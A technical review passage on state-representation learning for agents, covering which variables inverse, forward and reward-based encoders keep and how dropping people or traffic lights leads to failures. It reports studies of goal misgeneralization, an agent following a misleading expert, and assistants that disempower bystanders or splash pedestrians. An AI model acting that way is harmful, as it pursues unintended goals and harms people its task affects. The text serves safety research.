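The evidence for the researchers' answer comes from a test by Islam and colleagues with movable blocks, in which ACRO's codes kept both the agent and the block. The block had no effect on the agent's movement. When the agent pushed it off the grid, it reappeared on the opposite side, so it couldn't get stuck in a corner.

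After training, a classifier predicted the agent's position, the block's position and the exogenous noise from the code. It identified both positions every time on the 4 × 4 grids. Its lowest accuracy for the positions was on the 8 × 8 push grid, at 94.5 per cent for the agent and 99.6 per cent for the block. Its accuracy for the noise was 6.2 per cent on the 4 × 4 grids and 1.6 per cent on the 8 × 8 grids, about what guessing would achieve if the noise had as many values as the grid has squares.

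The corridor example shows why a multistep model needs the box's position. The robot is in cell 2 with a light box in cell 3, and two random presses later it is back in cell 2. The robot went right first if the box is now in cell 4, and left first if the box hasn't moved. Without the box's position, the model can only guess the first press. Over a single step, the robot's own position is enough to identify the press. Islam and colleagues make the same point about a robot hand that grips a block. The finger joints alone show what the hand did in the last step, but not how it came to hold the block.

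For the same reason, the representation would keep the position of a person whom the robot nudges from cell 3 to cell 4. However, the block test provided plenty of contact to learn from, and nobody would collect data about people in this way. An 8 × 8 grid has about 4,000 combinations of agent and block positions, so 500,000 samples provide an average of more than 100 for each.

### Recordings without contact

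Suppose the robot is in cell 0, presses a random button and is still in cell 0 at the next step. If cell 1 is empty, it must have pressed left. If someone is standing in cell 1, either button leaves the robot in cell 0, so the probability that it pressed left is 1/2. The best prediction of the button therefore depends on whether someone is in cell 1.

The benefit is small if such meetings are rare. Suppose someone is in cell 1 one time in a hundred when the robot is in cell 0. Knowing whether someone is there lowers the average penalty by 0.06 bits for the pairs of images in which the robot stays in cell 0, and by about 0.005 bits over all pairs of adjacent images. AC-State's original rule would still keep the person, but with such a small gain, the version that researchers train may drop the person to save codes. If the robot never meets anyone, there is no gain. A person who wanders unpredictably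 also makes the endogenous transitions random, as the random door does, so most of the theorems no longer apply.

Bastankhah and colleagues describe an agent standing next to a door that is open half the time. Their forward representation, which encodes the starting state, separates the open and closed cases because the agent can do more when the door is open. Their backward representation, which encodes the outcome, merges the two cases because the agent reaches both in the same ways. They recommend the backward representation for describing goals. If a person blocked the doorway half the time instead, a goal in this representation would be the same whether or not the person was there.

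Safety precautions make the recordings less informative about people the robot could push. Lamb and colleagues' theorem assumes that the agent tries every action in every state, including pressing right when someone is in the next cell. Engineers have good reason to prevent this. If they keep people out of the corridor while the robot practises, the smallest encoder that predicts perfectly will not represent people. If an operator instead steers the robot around people, their positions help predict the operator's actions, so the encoder may keep them.

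Even when the robot does affect someone, the camera may miss it. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, describe a self-driving car that drives through puddles without slowing down and splashes pedestrians, although its designers tested that it yields to them. By the time the water lands, the pedestrian may be out of a forward camera's view. In that case no later image shows the effect, so the splash can't help to predict how fast the car was going.

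Harmless recordings work better for people who react at a distance. Suppose a person in cell 4 steps back to cell 5 whenever the robot enters cell 3, and otherwise stands still. If the robot leaves cell 2 and returns two steps later, the person's position shows which way it went, just as the box did. If the person steps back only half the time, their position is weaker evidence. A person in cell 5 still shows that the robot went right first, but a person in cell 4 only lowers the probability of right to 1/3.

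The person must also react soon enough for the encoder to learn to record the reaction. The two images in each of ACRO's training pairs are at most 15 steps apart. Suppose the person tolerates the robot's noise and walks out 20 steps after it passes, looking no different until then. No training pair contains both the robot's approach and the person's absence, and the robot's later actions don't affect whether the person leaves, so training does not push the encoder to record that the person has gone. This example also breaks the assumption that each image reveals the state, because a person who is about to leave looks like one who will stay. No practical horizon is long enough to cover people who avoid a corridor for weeks after a bad experience.

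No published study appears to have trained a multistep inverse model in a scene with people whom the robot can block, push or frighten, and then checked whether the learned representation still includes them. In the experiments so far, the other agents were either passers-by or occupants of separate mazes, and dropping them counted as success.

### A parcel for someone in the corridor

The robot now has to deliver a parcel. It can leave the parcel in one cell, which ends the episode, and earns a reward of 1 if the person is in that cell. The person waits beside the robot's track without blocking it, and collects the parcel after the episode ends. If the training data come from random actions, the person's position never helps to predict an action, so the encoder represents only the robot's cell.

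In 90 per cent of the training episodes, the person stands in cell 3. The best policy that uses only the robot's cell always leaves the parcel in cell 3, and it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If the person is later equally likely to be in any of the six cells, the same policy succeeds about 17 per cent of the time. A policy that received the person's position could succeed every time in both situations.

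This resembles goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new conditions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a game in which the agent has to avoid obstacles and reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The delivery robot likewise carries its parcel to cell 3 without error and leaves it there, even if nobody is waiting.

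*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter definition, under which the system must also be capable of the intended goal in the new conditions. By its provisional test, a system is capable of a task if a little further training would make it do the task well. If the delivery robot's encoder is frozen, further training can't give the policy the person's location. The robot therefore fails the test, and its failure is one of capability under this definition.

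The distinction matters because remedies for one failure may not work for the other:

- **More varied training.** Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. The delivery robot already sees exceptions in 10 per cent of its episodes, and they don't help. If the person's cell were random in every training episode, the robot would still succeed only one time in six. At least the low score would expose the fault before anyone relied on the robot.
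- **Asking for help when policies disagree.** Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several learned functions that fit the training data and deferring to a human when they conflict. Policies trained on this encoder's codes would all choose cell 3, so no conflict would arise.
- **Training on the worst cases.** *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that minimizes the policy's largest shortfall from the best possible score. It proves that this objective rules out goal misgeneralization in its setting, whereas the usual one, maximizing the average score, does not. Methods based on the idea were also more robust in grid worlds, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. For the delivery robot, the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall picks a cell at random, which again succeeds one time in six.

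A baseline that Langosco and colleagues used would help detect the problem. They calculated how often an agent would hit the coin by accident if it couldn't see the coin. For the delivery robot, the corresponding rate is 90 per cent, so a trained robot that scores 90 per cent may look good but is doing no better than one that can't see the person.

The result changes if the person takes the parcel at once. Suppose the episode continues after the robot lets go, and the parcel disappears if it lands in the person's cell. The robot starts in cell 2 with the parcel, and three steps later it is back there and the parcel is gone. If the person is in cell 3, the robot must have gone right first, and if the person is in cell 1, it must have gone left. The person now affects what happens to the parcel, so they belong to the endogenous state, and the encoder needs their position to predict the action.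 Whether the robot can learn to find the person therefore depends on whether the recording stops at delivery.

CoinRun resembles the first version because touching the coin ends the episode. No pair of images spans the moment when the agent affects the coin, so an encoder trained on random play would probably discard the coin.

### When the background is misleading

The same filter can prevent goal misgeneralization. Suppose the robot must stop beside a box that it can push, and the box starts at either the left or the right end of the corridor. In 90 per cent of training episodes, a lamp outside the window happens to be on when the box is on the right and off when it is on the left. A policy that follows the lamp succeeds 90 per cent of the time in training, but only half the time once the lamp is unrelated to the box's position. If the encoder keeps the box and drops the lamp, the policy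 cannot learn to follow the lamp. ACRO's advantage when the background is a changing video suggests that the filter also works on real distractors.

This protection covers only cues that the agent cannot affect. Langosco and colleagues describe agents that learned unintended goals, including reaching the right-hand end of a level, reaching the upper right corner of a maze, and gathering keys even when there were more keys than chests. These goals depend on the agent's own position or on objects it picks up, so the filter would keep the information needed to pursue them. In CoinRun, the filter might remove the coin and leave the agent with only the misleading cue.

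### When the code includes the other agent

Keeping the other agent in the representation does not guarantee good behaviour. Shah and colleagues examined an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order, was also trained to predict the bot's relative position, and learned to follow the bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and scored far worse than an agent acting at random, although it could observe its own negative rewards.

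*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) had already reported this weakness in that agent. The paper attributes it to training with only near-perfect experts, and proposes adding noisy experts and experts with other objectives. Such variety can help this agent because its representation includes the other agent.

*Beyond Simulation* (2025) describes a related problem in world models that predict the movements of all road users together. Such a model may become biased towards futures that suit everyone, and it can then fail when some road users don't move as it predicts. In tests with one such model, including an object outside the model's control changed most traffic scenes little but changed many others a lot. During training, the proposed remedy replaces the model's predictions for randomly chosen road users with their recorded movements.

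### Preserving other people's options

Some researchers try to help or protect people without first finding out what those people want. *AvE* (2020) proposes an assistant that clears a person's path instead of carrying them to a goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase the influence of a person's actions on future states. The method's state includes both the robot and the human, and the researchers tested it in grid worlds and the cooperative cooking game Overcooked.

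Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power by the goals they could attain. If a person can be certain of attaining any one of k goals, their power is log₂ k bits. Suppose the goals in the corridor are to reach each of the six cells, ignoring the discount that the full formula applies to slow goals. A person in cell 0 with a clear path has log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. If the robot blocks the way by parking in cell 3, the person can reach only cells 0, 1 and 2, and their power falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. When several people are affected, the formula gives most weight to those with the least power. The robot doesn't need to know anyone's actual goal, but it does need a model of how people behave given their goals and of how the world responds to actions, and it can't build either from a code that contains only its own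 cell.

An assistant trained to help one person can harm another by reducing their influence over the environment. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, generated 400 layouts of a small grid world with a user, a bystander and an assistant trained to serve only the user. They measured how much the bystander's actions influenced the state three steps later. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, the trained assistants reduced this influence in 27 to 96 per cent of layouts, depending on what they could do and what they were trained to maximize.

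The rate was highest when the assistant acted on the user's inferred goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The rate was lowest for an assistant with the same abilities that was trained to increase the user's influence. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant had no reason to freeze the bystander because its calculations already allowed for the bystander's random movement.

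These assistants harmed the bystander even though their state included the bystander, so the cause was the objective and not a missing variable. Yang and colleagues then tried an objective that sums the user's and the bystander's influence. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's influence in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user's reward fell. An assistant could not pursue this joint objective if its encoder had discarded the bystander.

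Research on side effects raises the same difficulty. Saisubramanian and colleagues trace many side effects to agents whose models leave out part of the world, and one remedy they describe is a penalty learned from human feedback. Suppose the penalty for splashing a pedestrian is 10, and a pedestrian stands beside one puddle in ten. A car whose representation omits pedestrians can only learn the average penalty of 1 per puddle. It will therefore either slow at every puddle or splash every pedestrian beside one, depending on whether the penalty for slowing down is below or above 1.

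In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) add the expected future returns of others to the agent's reward, weighted by "caring coefficients". The agent needs only a probability distribution over value functions, which give the value of each final state to the others, and doesn't need to know who they are. In the parcel example, the value to the person is 1 if the parcel is in their cell and 0 otherwise. If the code omits the person, the agent can use only the training average for each cell. This average is 0.9 for cell 3, so the agent chooses cell 3 every time, even with a very high caring coefficient.

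*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) instead rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. This can give it a reason to interfere with people. For example, the robot might stop someone from carrying off a box that it could need later. The paper proposes comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and ignoring tasks that would have become impossible anyway. That comparison requires predicting what the person would do, which a model without the person cannot do.

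All these studies show what a robot could do with information about people. None of them used a state representation learned by predicting the robot's actions, so they don't show whether such a representation would keep that information.

### People whose wishes define the goal

Multistep inverse training gives the encoder little reason to represent the person whose wishes define the task. Saisubramanian and colleagues list a self-driving car's failure to detect a construction worker's hand signals as a safety-critical side effect. If the worker gives the same signals whatever the car does, the signals are exogenous and matter only through the reward, like the colour of the crossing light. If the worker waves the car on because it has arrived, the signal is endogenous, but training favours keeping it only if it helps predict the car's earlier actions.

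Wishes that people don't signal are harder still. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, give the example of a robot that carries a mug of coffee and may take into account how efficiently it moves or which way up it holds the mug. They argue that researchers should explicitly train a robot's representation to reflect what people care about, as well as for the task, because people ultimately judge its performance. An inverse model's training data contain no information about what people care about unless their wishes influenced the recorded actions.

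In *What Matters to You?* (2023), the person judges the outcome using one representation of the scene, and the robot calculates its reward using another. If the robot's representation leaves out the person's position, no reward function built on it can match the person's judgement of a delivery.

People's comparisons between outcomes can reveal what the representation is missing. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) uses such preferences to align a robot's visual representation with the person it serves. In the corridor, a person in cell 1 would prefer a parcel in cell 1 to one in cell 3, and a person in cell 3 would prefer the reverse. A score that depends only on the parcel's cell can't fit both preferences, so training on them pushes the encoder to keep information about the person.

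## Representations that keep uncontrollable variables the task needs

Asking people to compare outcomes can restore a missing variable to the representation. Other training methods can keep such variables from the start, but they need something a multistep inverse model doesn't, such as rewards, a larger model or advance knowledge of what actions do.

### Predicting the next code

Rakelly and colleagues showed that an inverse model can lose the falling fruit in *catcher*. They also proved that another objective is sufficient for every reward that depends only on the state. This objective trains the encoder to maximize the information that the current code and action carry about the next code. If the code and action predict future codes as well as the full state does, they predict future rewards equally well. The code therefore determines the value of an action, which is the average of those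 rewards.

The encoder's training objective must predict the next code from the action as well as the current code. Rakelly and colleagues gave the paddle a gripper that must be open to catch the fruit. A single action opens or closes it, so under random play the current image does not help predict whether it will be open in the next one. An encoder that learned to predict the next code without the action captured the gripper's state no better than chance. The agent could then at best move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random.

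An encoder trained by forward prediction keeps the colour of the crossing light if the light holds its colour for several steps. If the colour is random at every step, it does not affect the next code, so the encoder can leave it out and still reach the best possible score. The theorem does not cover this case, because the reward for crossing depends on both the action and the colour. If crossing on red left a visible trace, such as a car that has braked, the colour would help to predict the next image and the encoder would need to keep it.

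The drawback is that the encoder also keeps everything else that is predictable, including the 1,000-frame video on the corridor's screen. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that no smaller representation would be sufficient for every task.

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, measured this effect with Dreamer. Dreamer learns a world model, which predicts how codes and rewards change with each action, and trains its policy on sequences that the model generates. They trained Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run, using world models with half, the same and twice the usual number of parameters. With a plain background, model size hardly mattered. With videos in the background, returns were much lower and rose with model size. The task was the same in both cases, so the extra parameters must have gone into representing the background. Dreamer also reconstructs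 its images, so this is not a pure test of forward prediction.

### Letting the reward decide

Fu and colleagues' remedy, Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), trains two world models side by side. The task model is trained to predict the reward, and the distractor model is penalized if a separate predictor can predict the reward from the distractor model's code. Each model generates an image, and a learned mask blends the two into one that is trained to match the camera image. The policy receives only the task model's code.

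This split doesn't depend on controllability, so the task model may keep a variable that the agent can't affect. In one test, the agent had to push a blue block to a place marked by a red sphere, with other blocks present as distractors. The task model kept both the blue block and the sphere, whereas Dreamer often mistook a yellow distractor for the blue block. An inverse model trained on random pushes could discard the sphere, because it doesn't help predict those pushes.

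TIA depends on informative rewards. A random policy earns few rewards early in training, so little stops the distractor model from modeling the whole image and leaving the task model with nothing useful. If the distractor model learns nothing, the method is the same as Dreamer. Two weights control this balance, and in the simulated control tasks Fu and colleagues had to choose them separately for each environment.

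Bisimulation also uses rewards and can keep the crossing light, since crossing earns different amounts on red and green. However, the versions that neural networks can learn usually compare the rewards that the current policy earns. A robot that always waits earns 0 under both colours, so this comparison does not train the encoder to separate them. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) use such a version in *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models*. They also hide random blocks of the video and train the encoder so that the masked video's code matches the full video's. In their problem definition, the reward depends only on the endogenous state, which excludes the light.

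### When an uncontrollable variable is safe to drop

*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du et al., 2022) uses both controllability and reward. In its example, a person opens a curtain to let in sunlight and scares away a bird, while a plane crosses the sky. The person controls the curtain and the bird's flight but not the weather or the plane, and only the curtain and the weather affect how much light comes in. Opening the curtain is best whatever the weather, so the person can choose without knowing the weather.

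Wang and colleagues warn that this does not hold for the wind when sailing or for traffic lights when driving. Their method drops an uncontrollable variable only if it has no influence on the controllable ones and adds its own separate term to the reward. The world model has a part x, which changes with the agent's actions, and a part y, which evolves by itself. The predicted reward is

r = r_x(x) + r_y(y)

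and the policy receives only x. Many splits fit the same data, including one that puts everything in x, so training favours the fit with the least information in x.

The crossing reward cannot take this form. Suppose the recordings contain crossing and waiting equally often under each colour, and x records whether the robot crossed. If the colour is in y, the least-squares sum is wrong by 2.75 for every combination of colour and action. For example, it predicts −1.75 for crossing on green, which actually earns 1. Predicting the rewards exactly requires putting the colour in x, where the policy can use it.

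In practice, training minimizes a sum of prediction errors and information penalties, and the penalty on x is at least as large as the one on y. If crossings are rare in the recordings, the sum may be lowest when the colour stays in y, despite the prediction errors this causes. If the robot has never crossed, every reward is 0, so the model can't learn from the recordings that the reward depends on the colour.

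Wang and colleagues tested the method on RoboDesk, a simulated desk where a robot presses a button to turn a television picture green. The television plays videos, the lights flicker and the camera shakes. The x part tracked the arm, the button, the desk light and the greenness of the picture, while the y part captured the video and the camera movement. They also trained agents on three simulated movement tasks. The table gives the average returns of policies trained with each world model.

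| Distraction | Denoised MDP | TIA | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 801 | 770 | 849 |
| Video background | 598 | 407 | 228 |
| Video and noisy sensor | 563 | 261 | 212 |
| Video and shaking camera | 254 | 152 | 99 |

TIA's mask handles a shaking camera badly because the shaking moves the agent and the background together. CURL, the contrastive method that compares randomly cropped copies of an image, scored 390 with the shaking camera, better than all three. Random crops resemble the shaking.

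Liu, Huang and colleagues object in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* that a policy needs every variable that affects the reward, whether or not the agent controls it. Their method, IFactor, sorts variables into four groups by whether the agent controls them and whether they are relevant to the reward. It lets the groups influence one another over time and gives the policy both reward-relevant groups. A variable is relevant if it affects any later reward, so the fruit's column is relevant while the fruit is still in the air.

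On RoboDesk, a policy trained on IFactor's two reward-relevant groups did better than one trained on the controllable, relevant group alone or on all four groups. Overall, IFactor scored about the same as Denoised MDPs. In theory, both methods would also keep the crossing light, since an exact fit would put it in x in Denoised MDPs and in the uncontrollable, relevant group in IFactor.

In IFactor, a variable counts as controllable only if an action affects it at the very next step. In a test with a pole balanced on a cart, IFactor classified the cart's position as controllable and the pole's angle as uncontrollable, because a push affects the pole one step later than the cart. A policy that received only the controllable variables would have lacked the angle, which it needed to balance the pole.

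Liu and colleagues prove that their method can recover each of the four groups, up to a relabelling of its values. The proof assumes that the images and returns together determine all the hidden variables, and that these variables influence one another only from one step to the next. On artificial data that met these conditions, the recovered groups matched the true ones with an average R² of 0.98.

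### Sorting without discarding

A representation can separate the variables an agent controls from those it doesn't and still keep both. Iso-Dream (Pan, Zhu and colleagues) uses an inverse model to put controllable and uncontrollable changes on separate branches of a world model, with driving as a motivating case. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar structure to a pretrained world model that has 350 million parameters and was trained on recordings of 200 tasks.

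The frame encoder stays frozen. Four small networks re-encode its output into four groups of equal size, one for each combination of controllable or not and reward-relevant or not. Only the two controllable groups receive the action, and a reward predictor takes only the two reward-relevant groups as input. The four groups together must reconstruct the encoder's output. Jha and colleagues then retrain the model's future predictor to predict the four groups. The two training stages took 72 and 140 GPU-hours.

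An agent plans with either model by searching for actions with a high predicted reward. The table gives average scores, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1.

| Tasks | Number of tasks | Original model | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 10 | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| New background | 2 | 0.088 | 0.246 |
| New object | 1 | 0.005 | 0.222 |
| New maze layout | 3 | 0.432 | 0.377 |
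| New environment | 4 | 0.028 | −0.055 |

On the six tasks with a new background, object or layout, the average score rose from 0.246 to 0.307. On the tasks seen in training, a copy of the original model that got the same amount of extra training without the four groups scored 0.167, so the extra training does not explain the gain. But the two models were tested on only 20 episodes per task and the copy on ten, and Jha and colleagues ran no significance tests. Both models also remain far below the expert.

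Jha and colleagues also replayed the same movements in front of two backgrounds and measured which groups changed. In the two tasks tested, 79 and 74 per cent of the change fell in the reward-irrelevant groups, compared with 44 and 46 per cent in the corresponding parts of the original code. They did not test whether something that affects the reward stays in the reward-relevant groups. Putting a crossing light in the wrong group would do limited harm, because the retrained model predicts rewards from all four groups. This also means the planner still has to use a model that represents the background.

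### Learning from influence

Bastankhah and colleagues train the agent to maximize empowerment, which measures how much information the outcome gives about the skill the agent used. A skill is one of a set of policies the agent can choose from. A robot that starts in cell 0 and makes five moves can end in any of the six cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The video frame after five steps is the same whatever the robot does, so it adds nothing to the robot's empowerment.

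Their theorem is that at least one policy with the highest empowerment ignores control-irrelevant variables. The proof shows that for any policy that reacts to such a variable, another policy without that reaction reaches the same control-relevant outcomes equally often. If the agent uses policies that ignore these variables, and the codes hold only what is needed to identify the skill, the codes do not vary with the noise. This result also requires that the noise can move from any of its states to any other.

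They tested this in a maze, on a simulated four-legged robot and in a kitchen seen through a camera, and added random noise that persisted over time. Changing a true variable moved the code at least about a thousand times as much as changing a noise variable. Agents trained on the frozen codes earned much higher returns than agents trained on the noisy observations. In the maze, a linear function of the code recovered the position almost perfectly. The codes also stayed insensitive to noise when the researchers made the networks much larger.

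It is less certain that the codes keep uncontrollable variables that affect movement, such as a door. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that the backward representation, which encodes outcomes, separates all control-relevant states if the transitions between these states are deterministic and, for any two of them, some starting state leads to both in exactly n steps. But if a door opens and closes deterministically, whatever the agent does, the starting state fixes its position after n steps. No starting state can then lead to both an open door and a closed one, so the two conditions can't both hold for a door that changes, and the proof covers only what the agent controls. The forward representation can separate an open door from a closed one, as in the earlier example, but Bastankhah and colleagues also prove that in some worlds the two representations together miss control-relevant features.

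The representation does not keep a variable that matters only to the reward. Bastankhah and colleagues claim sufficiency only for rewards that depend on the control-relevant variables, which do not include the crossing light. The method also needs an agent that can act in the world, so it cannot learn from existing recordings alone.

### Planning with the exogenous state in view

Maran and colleagues keep every exogenous variable and reduce the cost of learning in another way. They measure regret, the total reward by which the agent falls short of the best policy over K episodes. With X exogenous states and H steps per episode, the regret of their model-based algorithm is at most of the order of

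H² × √(X × K) + H³ × X²

leaving out logarithmic factors. For a standard algorithm with S endogenous states and A actions, the corresponding bound is H² × √(X × S × A × K) + H³ × (X × S)² × A. After many episodes the first term dominates. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid regret that grows like √(X × K).

S and A drop out because the agent already knows what its actions do. If the light turns from red to green while the robot is in cell 2, the agent can update its estimates for all six cells and both actions.

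In a taxi game on a grid of 25 squares, random traffic could block any of three places, giving eight exogenous states. The algorithm reached the best policy within a few episodes, while the standard algorithm needed thousands. In a share-selling task with 1,000 possible prices, a version of the algorithm that learns values directly converged within 10 to 100 episodes. PPO eventually earned a similar return but was unstable during training.

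These results assume a small number of known states, so they don't solve the problem of learning from images. Irrelevant exogenous variables also still make the bound larger. The corridor has 12,000 exogenous states when the screen, the light and the person are all included, but the light alone has two. Keeping only the light would make the first term of the bound about 77 times smaller and the second 36 million times smaller. A filter based on reward could remove the screen and keep the light, which a filter based on control cannot do.

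### Checking a trained encoder

Whichever method produced an encoder, it's possible to test whether its code contains what the goal needs. The test requires labelled images and a way to change one thing in the scene at a time. For the robot that delivers a parcel to a person, it goes as follows:

1. **List the variables that the goal mentions**, whether or not the robot can affect them. Here they are the cells of the robot, the parcel and the person.
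2. **Freeze the encoder and train a small decoder for each variable.** The decoder receives the code and predicts the variable, and its score on new images should be well above guessing. If the person stands in cell 3 in 90 per cent of the images, a decoder that always answers "cell 3" is right 90 per cent of the time. With the person equally often in each cell, guessing is right only 17 per cent of the time.
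3. **Change each variable alone and measure how far the code moves.** The person can walk from cell to cell while the robot and the parcel stay put. This exposes a decoder that relies on a coincidence, such as the daylight if the person always stands in cell 3 in the morning and in cell 1 in the evening.
4. **Train the same decoders on an encoder that sees everything**, for instance one trained together with the decoders on the full images.

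The comparison in the last step helps to locate the fault.

| Decoder on the frozen code | Decoder with full images | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| works | works | The code contains the variable |
| fails | works | The encoder dropped the variable |
| fails | fails | The camera doesn't show it, or there are too few labelled images |
| works | fails | The full images need more training data |

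Rakelly and colleagues' decoder for the fruit is an example of the second step. A working decoder does not guarantee a good policy, since it may pick up a faint trace that the policy never learns to use, so it is still worth comparing policy returns as described earlier. The check also covers only the variables on the list, so it would not reveal that a construction worker's hand signals were missing if nobody had listed them.

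### What rewards can repair

While the encoder is still being trained, also training it to predict rewards can restore a missing variable. If a robot crosses on both colours, its cell alone is not enough to predict its rewards, so encoding the colour reduces the prediction error. The training data must include crossings on both colours, and the encoder must be trained to predict later rewards as well as the current one, because predicting only the current reward isn't enough in the fruit example.

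Once the encoder is frozen and gives red and green the same code, changing the rewards can only change the robot's behaviour in the same way under both colours, so no penalty can make it wait for green. In the earlier example, where the light is green 95 per cent of the time, the robot always crosses. If the penalty for crossing on red doubles to 20, crossing earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05 on average, so the robot never crosses.

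Engineers can add the missing information by giving the policy a second input alongside the frozen code, such as the output of a separate light detector, or by resuming training of the encoder with rewards. Both options need the original images. If someone has stored only the codes to save space, those recordings no longer contain the light's colour, and the robot has to collect new ones.
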